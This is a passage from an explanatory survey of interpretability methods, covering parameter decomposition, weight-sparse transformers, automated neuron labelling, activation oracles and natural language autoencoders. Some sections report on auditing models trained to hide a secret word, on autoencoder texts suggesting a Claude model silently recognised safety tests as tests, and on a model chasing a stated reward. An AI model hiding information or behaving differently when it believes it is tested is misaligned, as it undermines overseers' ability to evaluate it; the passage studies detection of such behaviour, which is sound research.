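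For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches that of the original network. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.

The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, so dividing a model of 67 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers. Researchers also had to specify in advance how many components an input uses, which nobody knows for a real network, and the results were good only for a narrow range of settings. The gradient scores also often estimate the effect of an ablation poorly.

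In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all of these faults. They made each component a rank-one matrix in a single layer:

C = u vᵀ

Each component has the same form as a term in a singular value decomposition, with a read direction v and a write direction u. But the directions of different components needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. For a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix, each component takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix.

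A small trained network replaces gradient scores and predicts how far each component can be ablated on a given input. Training checks the predictions by weakening the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts. The method found the mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the attribution-based version could barely decompose.

Christensen and Smith's *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) extended this method to transformers. They gave the predictors attention because a predictor that sees one token at a time cannot distinguish the "bank" in "river bank" from the "bank" in "bank manager". In a two-layer toy model that had to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token that followed it, the method found a single component in five of the six query, key and value matrices. The sixth had 11, probably because it has to convey which of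 128 tokens to output.

They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 components were active. Two of these, in the first MLP, responded to parts of Bryant's name, and suppressing them made "basketball" much less likely but hardly affected "golf". However, Christensen and Smith point out that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can use the idle components to build a new mechanism instead of finding the existing one. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time.

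### Removing components in any combination

Suppose that on some input one component adds 3 to an output and another adds −3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so if we test components by removing all the supposedly unneeded ones together, we will conclude that both are unimportant. But removing only one shifts the output by 3. Both contribute to the output on this input, so a description that omits them predicts the right output but misdescribes how the network computes it.

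In the 2026 version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay nearly the same no matter which unimportant components are wholly or partly removed. They illustrate the need for this with a fake decomposition. Each training text gets its own component, which produces the right output for that text and is marked as unimportant for all others. One more component makes the sum equal the original weights. If we keep only each text's own component, every output is correct, but the components are just a lookup table and contain no information about the network's mechanisms. This decomposition fails the requirement because the other components interfere with the output when some of them stay switched on.

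Feature splitting should fail for the same reason. If training replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies, leaving several on would make their combined effect too large.

The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of different texts. If one set of components is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should give roughly the right output for both. Without this property, explanations of many single texts might never combine into an explanation of the model.

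There are too many combinations of components to test them all, and random masks tend to miss the harmful ones. For example, if half of 200 unneeded components add 0.1 to an output and the other half subtract 0.1, weakening them all by random amounts typically shifts the output by about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the hundred that subtract shifts it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random masks had harmful combinations like this, which made the predictions worse than random guesses. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for such combinations during training.

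### Importance, masks and the five losses

They applied it to their four-layer language model, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. That left 24 matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer. They wrote each one as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components fail to cover. There were 38,912 components at the start of training. Bushnaq and colleagues call them subcomponents and reserve "component" for a group that works together, but they rarely needed the groups, because most of the rank-one pieces made sense by themselves.

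A second network assigns every component a causal importance g at every token. A value of 0 means we should be able to remove any fraction of the component without affecting the output, and 1 means the component has to stay. The network is a transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices. Nobody has interpreted this transformer, whose stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

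The importance sets a lower limit on each component's mask m, the number by which we multiply the component:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever the value of r. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, it is 0.65. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work without it. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

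| Loss | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model when r is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when r is chosen to make it large | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + the component's total gᵖ in the batch), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
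| Leftover | The mean square of the entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

For the adversarial loss, an optimiser adjusts r to raise the divergence. It makes three adjustments per training step, starting from the previous step's final r, which takes less compute than starting afresh. The stochastic loss keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

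The importance minimality penalty pushes the importances of as many components as possible towards zero. It sums the importances, each raised to a power p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the sum at first but about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty becomes more like a count of the components in use.

The distance network shows why frequency minimality is needed. Its first matrix is already rank one, with u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1). The product v · x is x1 − x2, which switches on the first neuron when it is positive and the second when it is negative. Suppose a batch has eight inputs, four with x1 larger and four with x2 larger. The undivided matrix is important on all eight, while A and B are important on four each. Importance minimality gives a total of 8 in both cases, so it gives no reason to split the matrix. The frequency penalty,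 before averaging, is lower for A and B (2 · 4 · log₂ 5 = 18.6) than for the undivided matrix (8 · log₂ 9 = 25.4).

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same merging in some of their decompositions, where a component took part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of v · x. They chose the logarithm mainly by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

### How much of the model the components reproduce

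Of the 9,972 components still in use at the end of training, 3,709 were in the first layer and only 848 in the second. The model needs about 205 of them per token, and its loss is between 2.72 and 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared these results with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders that replaced all four MLPs of the same model. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each MLP's output, the decomposition raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or active weights. But the comparison favoured their method because they had trained it to match the model's final output, which is close to what the test measured.

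They therefore trained further transcoders to match the final output too. Each transcoder could receive the original model's activations, or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace one MLP at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders.

| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors included |
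| Earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| One MLP replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The decomposition no longer outperforms transcoders in every comparison. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained and tested on original activations raised the loss by 0.23, while the decomposition raised it by 0.42. But the transcoders did far worse under conditions they had not been trained for. Some of them had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which a faithful copy of an MLP would not need to do. The decomposition's performance varied less across conditions, which is evidence in its favour, though training with many kinds of mask had also prepared it for a wider range of conditions.

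### Does the method find the same components each time?

Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, twice and four times the original number of components available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither the error nor the number active per token changed much. (This count is lower than 9,972 because they used a different criterion, counting only components active at least once in a million tokens.) By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

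To check that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones, the researchers compared the directions that features write to. In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of features had more than one close match in the version with 32,000. The figure was 2.7% when they compared the smallest decomposition with the largest.

The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because components from separate runs resemble one another only loosely, so few are likely to have even one close match in another run, let alone two. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each component with its most similar counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole components. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, but those trained on the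 final output scored only 0.44.

The flat count is better evidence against splitting. The method settles on a stable number of components, but they may not be the same ones each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, none of them should be treated as the definitive list of the network's mechanisms.

### Attention spread across heads

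Transcoders don't cover attention, so it needs other methods, but parameter decomposition works on attention matrices in the same way as on other weight matrices. Each query or key component spans all the heads in its layer, so the method can find a mechanism that several heads share.

A head's score for position j from position i becomes a sum over pairs of components:

score(i, j) = Σ (xᵢ · v_q) · (u_q · u_k) · (v_k · xⱼ)

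The subscript q stands for a query component and k for a key component, and each head uses its own part of u_q and u_k. The middle factor also depends on the distance between the two positions because of how the model encodes position. In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key components were in use, which makes 720 pairs for each head. The pairs are the same for every text, and most contribute little.

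One pair of almost permanently active components produces attention to the previous few tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the pair's query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query component had no noticeable effect. This is good causal evidence that the heads share the mechanism. Earlier research would have attributed this attention to a single "previous token head", and the layer does have one head that specialises in it.

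The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and a few connecting words. This interaction is strongest at longer distances and directs several heads towards the last boundary in the text. Another query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with a key component for the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", mainly in one head and less in another. The detector is crude and often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for these two behaviours comes from weights and attention patterns on example texts, without the ablation that supports the behaviour described earlier.

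### A small circuit that works too well

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the components responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues recomputed the importances for this one prediction. When they required only that the remaining components produce "her", six components were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

The six components are easy to interpret. Four carry information about the princess's sex from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But when an adversary could restore parts of the removed components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The model evidently has many other components that affect this prediction, and the small circuit did better than the full model because it left out those that favour different words.

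When Bushnaq and colleagues required the circuit to withstand an adversary during the search, it grew to 150 components. It still wasn't complete, since adversarial masks lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. They didn't try to explain all 150 components. They suspect that many published circuits have the same fault as the six-component circuit, because researchers usually find circuits by removing everything else at once.

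### Editing one component by hand

A rank-one component has a single write direction, so replacing that direction may change what the component does. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component in the third layer's MLP that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They changed its write direction to that of the unembedding vector for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

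For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit. The researchers had picked a task for which the model has a few dedicated components, so the edit shows what is possible in a favourable case. The edit's advantage is that it needed no training examples, whereas the researchers used the component itself to find examples for the adapters.

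### How far the guarantee extends

The argument for this method depends on unimportant components being removable in any combination, and in practice they are not. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving an adversary more and more steps in which to find harmful masks, using the same masks for every text in a batch of 128:

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
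|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. By 160 steps, the adversary has made the model much worse than uniform guessing, using only components that were supposed not to matter.

Some of this failure is acceptable. In the example with 200 small effects of plus or minus 0.1, we would want to say that the network isn't really using those components, yet an adversary can always keep only the hundred with the same sign. Demanding complete robustness would rule out short explanations of any network with superposition. Using the same masks for many texts makes such coincidences harder to exploit, so damage across a whole batch is more likely to point to a systematic fault. These masks were shared in that way, so the steep rise in the table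 is hard to dismiss as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is achievable, and say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single texts to make sense.

Even a perfect list of components would not explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs that estimate how strongly one component affects another on a particular text, but one cannot calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. That would require a description of how the components combine inside each nonlinear function, which the researchers have only begun to study. The model they used is also tiny by current standards.

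### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network with so few connections that it is easier to follow, instead of taking a finished one apart. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

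They then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple tasks in Python code by removing as many neurons and other units as they could while the model still did the task well. They fixed each removed unit's activation at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a normally trained model with the same loss on ordinary text.

One task requires the model to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the circuit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Removing only the circuit's units left the model unable to do the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. Testing both is a stronger check than testing sufficiency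 alone, but it covers only two of the many possible combinations of units to remove.

For a given size, a model with sparser weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and the other researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, because current chips are designed to multiply full matrices.

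Studying a sparse model also explains only that model, as with the additive networks that Tsang and colleagues trained. The OpenAI researchers report early attempts to overcome this limit by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings that translate activations between the two. The mappings can then carry a change to a readable part of the sparse model over to the dense one. But the explanation of the dense model is only as good as the mappings, so there is again a risk of studying a stand-in that computes its answers differently, which parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

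## Describing components in short statements

However researchers divide a network, they still need to describe what each part does. In the work on pen strokes, emoticons and attribution graphs, people wrote these descriptions by looking at examples. Nobody can do that for a dictionary of 16 million features, so researchers use language models for most of the labelling.

### How automatic labelling works

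The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and keep the ones on which the component is most active.
2. Show these texts to a language model (the explainer) with the activations marked, and ask for a short statement of what they have in common.
3. Give the statement and some texts to another language model (the simulator), which predicts the component's activation on every token.
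4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this procedure to GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the explainer. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones â:

score = cov(a, â) / (σ(a) · σ(â))

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

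OpenAI published a statement for each of the model's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the statements, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. Scores were lower for larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its statements, but statements written by people were still better.

A low score is hard to interpret because the statement may be wrong, the simulator may have applied a good statement badly, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things and have no short description. High scores can also mislead. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues took the statements with the highest GPT-4 scores and tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its statement and on no others. They found high error rates.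 When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the stated concepts to the output.

### Two statements that fit the same data

A wrong statement can get a perfect score. For example, if we collect the distance network's outputs only for inputs of 0 and 1, they fit both "the inputs differ" and "how far apart the inputs are".

| Input | Network's output | Prediction from "the inputs differ" | Prediction from "how far apart the inputs are" |
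|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both statements have a correlation of 1 on the first four rows, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. At (3, 1), the first statement predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, which is the correct value.

Even a wider test can give inaccurate statements high scores. Over all 16 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 3, "the inputs differ" still has a correlation of 0.75 with the output, not far below the 0.8 that counted as a success for GPT-2 XL. Correlation also ignores scale, so "five times the distance between the inputs" would score 1, the maximum. A better test uses inputs for which the competing statements predict different outputs.

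Using only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly causes a different error. If the inputs range from 0 to 10, the network's first neuron is most active at (10, 0), (10, 1) and (9, 0). An explainer given only these inputs might write "x1 is near 10 and x2 is near 0", and miss that the neuron is also active at (3, 1). Giving the explainer examples from the whole range of activations, including some where the neuron is off, makes this mistake less likely.

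### Other ways to score a statement

By 2025 there were many more scores. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sort them into five families.

| Kind of score | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted and real activations | Also measures the simulator's skill |
| Input-based | Activity on texts that fit the statement and on texts that don't | Ignores the component's effect |
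| Output-based | The effect of changing the component and the effect the statement implies | Needs interventions on the model |
| Similarity | The statement and a reference label, compared as text | Usually needs a label known to be right |
| Human judgement | The statement and a person's reading of examples | Slow, costly and often ambiguous |

Some newer simulation scores require only yes-or-no answers, which are easier to produce than a number for each token. In "detection", the model predicts whether a text would activate the component at all. In "fuzzing", it receives a text with some words highlighted and predicts whether those are the words that activate the component.

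Input-based scores measure two things:

purity = share of the texts fitting the statement that activate the component

coverage = share of the texts activating the component that fit the statement

An "animal" feature can stop activating for dogs when a narrower "dog" feature absorbs those cases. The label "animals" still has perfect coverage, since every text that activates the feature is about an animal. But if a tenth of all texts about animals are about dogs, the label's purity is only 90%. A test that uses only activating texts would not reveal this gap.

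Other methods give a component more than one statement. PRISM (Kopf and others, 2025) does this for components that respond to several concepts. Feldhus and Kopf mention evidence that a neuron can represent different concepts at different activation strengths, in which case a single label is wrong for part of its range.

None of these scores has a fixed pass mark, and Ye and colleagues found that labels can score fairly well even for an untrained model. Feldhus and Kopf want a standard benchmark of components with agreed descriptions. They also note that most automatic scores still measure correlation rather than cause.

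### Intruder detection

Most of these scores need a statement first, so they conflate whether the component has a recognisable pattern with whether the explainer described it correctly. Intruder detection tests only for the pattern. A judge sees, say, four texts that activate the component and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Chang and colleagues (2009) introduced the idea in research on topic models, where they asked people to find the word that didn't belong to a topic. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted it to the features of sparse autoencoders.

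For the first neuron of the distance network, the judge might see (1, 0), (4, 2), (9, 8), (6, 1) and (2, 5). The last pair is the intruder because it is the only one in which x2 is larger than x1. A judge could find it without being able to state the rule, so the test also works for patterns that have no name. If the intruder is easy to spot but the label scores badly, the problem is probably the label.

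How hard it is to spot the intruder depends on how similar it is to the other texts. If the other four are about animals, anyone can reject an intruder about tax law, so success shows only that the component has a rough theme. An intruder about a dog would test whether the judge had noticed that none of the four is about dogs. Even a perfect result doesn't give the researcher a description of the component.

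### What activates a component and what it causes

OpenAI acknowledges that its method describes only the inputs a neuron responds to, not the neuron's effect. In its example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Conversely, the distance network's two neurons respond to different inputs, "x1 is larger" and "x2 is larger", but both raise the output.

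In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) labelled features by their effects on the model's output rather than by the texts that activate them. They either strengthened a feature and recorded which tokens became more likely, or multiplied its direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. These labels predicted a feature's effects better than labels based on activating texts. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best for predicting both the inputs that activate a feature and its effects.

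In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) separate features that detect a word from those that promote it. They start with the attribution graph for one prompt, then check where the same features are active on four or five related prompts. One feature in a small Gemma model was most active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so from that prompt alone it looks like a detector for "is". On the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo's rules therefore label it "Say (capital)".

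The rules put 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight labelled groups. To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and strengthened those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Intervening on random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%, and intervening on the features with the most influence in the graph worked for 4.2%. For each pair, they kept the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths, but the random features had the same advantage.

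Without any adjustment, the method succeeded for 78% of pairs in a task about books and their authors, 42% for products and company founders, and 19% for paintings and the first names of painters. So how reliably the labels identify features with the right effect depends on the kind of question. The tests also assess whole groups of features, so a few mislabelled features in a good group could go unnoticed.

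### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can propose a statement about a component, run the component on new inputs it chooses, and revise the statement based on the results. An explainer that receives a fixed set of texts can't choose new ones to resolve a doubt. With access to the distance network, an agent could try (3, 1) and reject "the inputs differ" after a single experiment.

Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) built such agents and a benchmark for them called FIND ("function interpretation and description"). Nobody knows the right description of a neuron in a real network, so FIND uses functions that the researchers constructed and can describe correctly. Some take numbers and others take text, and many have complications such as noise or a range of inputs on which they behave differently. The agent can run a function on any input but can't see its code.

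Agents built on ordinary language models sometimes worked out how a function was put together. More often, they described its overall behaviour correctly but missed local details. For example, an agent might report that a function is a straight line but overlook a short interval where it is constant. The agent has to suspect such an exception before it can choose an input that reveals it.

In 2024 some of the same researchers built MAIA, an agent that creates and edits pictures to test the neurons of image models. They found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts. FIND is a useful check on such agents because its answers are known, but its functions are in one way easier to describe than real components, since people designed each function to have a description and a neuron may not have one.

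### Models that put activations into words

The methods so far label a component once, for all inputs. Activation verbalisers are language models that describe what another model's activations contain on one particular input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model under study to answer questions about its activations. They put placeholder tokens in the question, and at each one add an activation v to the oracle's own early activation h, scaled to the same length:

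h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The question might be "Is this sentiment positive?" Training used about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about a chat model's instructions, answering yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. The researchers know every answer because they have the original text.

In the interesting tests, the oracle has to report something that the text doesn't contain. In one, the model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, even though it had never been trained on activations from a model with such a secret. In another test, models learned facts about invented people, and the oracle was given only activations from a sentence containing a person's name. It gave the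 right fact about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These results show that oracles can extract information from activations that isn't in the prompt. But when an answer is wrong four times out of five, it is only a hypothesis to test, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess without expressing doubt. Oracles can also miss a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

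Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. The score for both is

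variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The structure resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but with a text in the middle instead of a list of features.

Starting from two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's guesses about what a model reading each of many texts would be attending to. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser more for closer reconstructions, raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

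The NLA's texts have been useful for audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched languages. Because of this, the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. It is hard to see what question to an oracle would have led to the same discovery.

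The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing the NLA's text. Opus was completing a couplet in which "rabbit" was the expected rhyme for "grab it". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the text, reconstructed an activation from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made the model more likely to follow a user's request instead of chasing a stated reward. This is better evidence than the couplet, because the model did not go on to write the edited words.

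Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The resulting text revealed the secret word for most of the models that had one.

### Reconstruction doesn't make a text true

An NLA for the distance network's hidden activations could reconstruct them perfectly even if every text it produced were false. For (2, 0), a truthful verbaliser would write "x1 is larger by 2". Another verbaliser might always write the opposite, in this case "x2 is larger by 2", and its reconstructor could learn to swap x1 and x2 back.

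Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general argument that reconstruction shows a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can do this as well as a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

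The 2026 post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this argument by comparing two NLAs for a small Qwen model, one trained normally and the other trained from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal one explained 70% of the variance and the other 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. This may be because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word contributes most to the reconstruction.

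The normal NLA's claims were not much more truthful. The share that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. This was a small model with little training data, and the post gives better figures for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, whose claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. But the Opus NLA explained less of the variance (61%), so good reconstruction was a poor sign of true claims there too.

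Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately in four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only the NLA's text picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. But the original text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are wrong, but they convey that the passage is about someone's real name.

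When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Either way, more training of this kind doesn't fix the problem.

Lek and colleagues also show that reconstruction can fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a text, the lowest possible error is

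2 − 2‖μ‖

Without any text, μ is zero and the error is 2. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the same statement identifies it as "right" and the verbaliser is rewarded. They report that this keeps much of the usefulness and limits the growth in unsupported claims, but the reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

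### Detecting invented content

Researchers have the text that produced the activation, so the simplest way to check a description is to split it into single claims and have a language model compare each with that text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges claims one by one, but its criteria are whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Checking claims against the text counts the most valuable ones as unsupported, because they are about things the text doesn't mention, such as a secret word or a belief that the user is Russian. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim describes the model's computation.

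Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran their NLA on ten neighbouring tokens and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a similar remedy for oracles, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. But agreement can't reveal an error that the verbaliser makes every time. Deleting a claim and measuring the harm to the reconstruction works less well. Deleting true claims did more harm on average, but the differences were too noisy to judge a single claim.

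Claims about what a model believes can't be checked against a text. When NLA texts suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect such a belief and looked for a matching change in the texts. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate of such claims in the texts or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. These results support the claim that the texts track something real, but they don't show that the rate measures how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

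Bazzani and Mossing (2026) look for questions that have known answers but that the model itself can't reliably answer (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language more accurately from the NLA texts than from the original documents. The NLA had therefore extracted information from the model's activations that was missing from the model's answers.

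Their other tests were less encouraging. One used the NLA to judge whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Performance improved early on, but neither longer training nor a better design improved it further. This may be because an activation contains little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint. In some other tests, longer training made the texts less useful even as the reconstructions improved.

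They also rewarded the verbaliser directly for true claims and penalised it for false ones. Doing this in a short final phase made the texts substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, which is a way to avoid false claims.

### Building statements into the model

A label added after training can be wrong without affecting the network. Several proposals avoid this by making the statements part of the computation.

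Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their networks first estimate a list of named concepts and then compute the answer from those estimates alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

One network identified bird species from attributes such as wing colour, and another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from findings that doctors use. A person can correct one of these concepts if the network got it wrong and see how the answer changes. These models work, but someone has to choose the concepts and label training examples with them.

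The named concepts may also carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose we give the distance network a bottleneck with one concept, "the inputs differ". If the concept can only be 0 or 1, the network has to give the same output for (3, 1) and (9, 1). If it can be any probability, training could make it, for example, 0.6 for inputs that are 1 apart and 0.7 for inputs that are 2 apart. The second part of the network could then recover the distance from a number that we read as confidence. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found this kind of leakage in concept models. Allowing only 0 or 1 prevents it but somewhat reduces accuracy.

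Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use statements as parts of statistical models. In their version of cluster analysis, each cluster is represented by a sentence such as "discusses COVID" instead of a list of numbers marking its centre, and they use a language model to check whether the sentence is true of each text. A sentence can't be adjusted in small steps, so the algorithm first fits a continuous vector in its place, then prompts a language model for sentences that match the vector and keeps the best. They used the method to sort chatbot conversations, follow how topics change over time, and find the kinds of question on which one language model does better than another. The statements describe a dataset rather than the inside of a network.

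Imitative generalisation, which Barnes described in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, concerns what to believe about new cases. Ordinary training picks whatever function fits the labelled data, and it may fit for a bad reason, such as recognising huskies by the snow behind them. Barnes proposes a search for a hypothesis z that people can read, chosen to maximise

log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

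The first term is how plausible people find the hypothesis z, and the second is how well they could predict the known labels if they believed it. People, or a model that imitates them, then use z to label the new cases. A person would find it implausible that snow makes a dog a husky, so that hypothesis would score badly even if it fitted every photograph.

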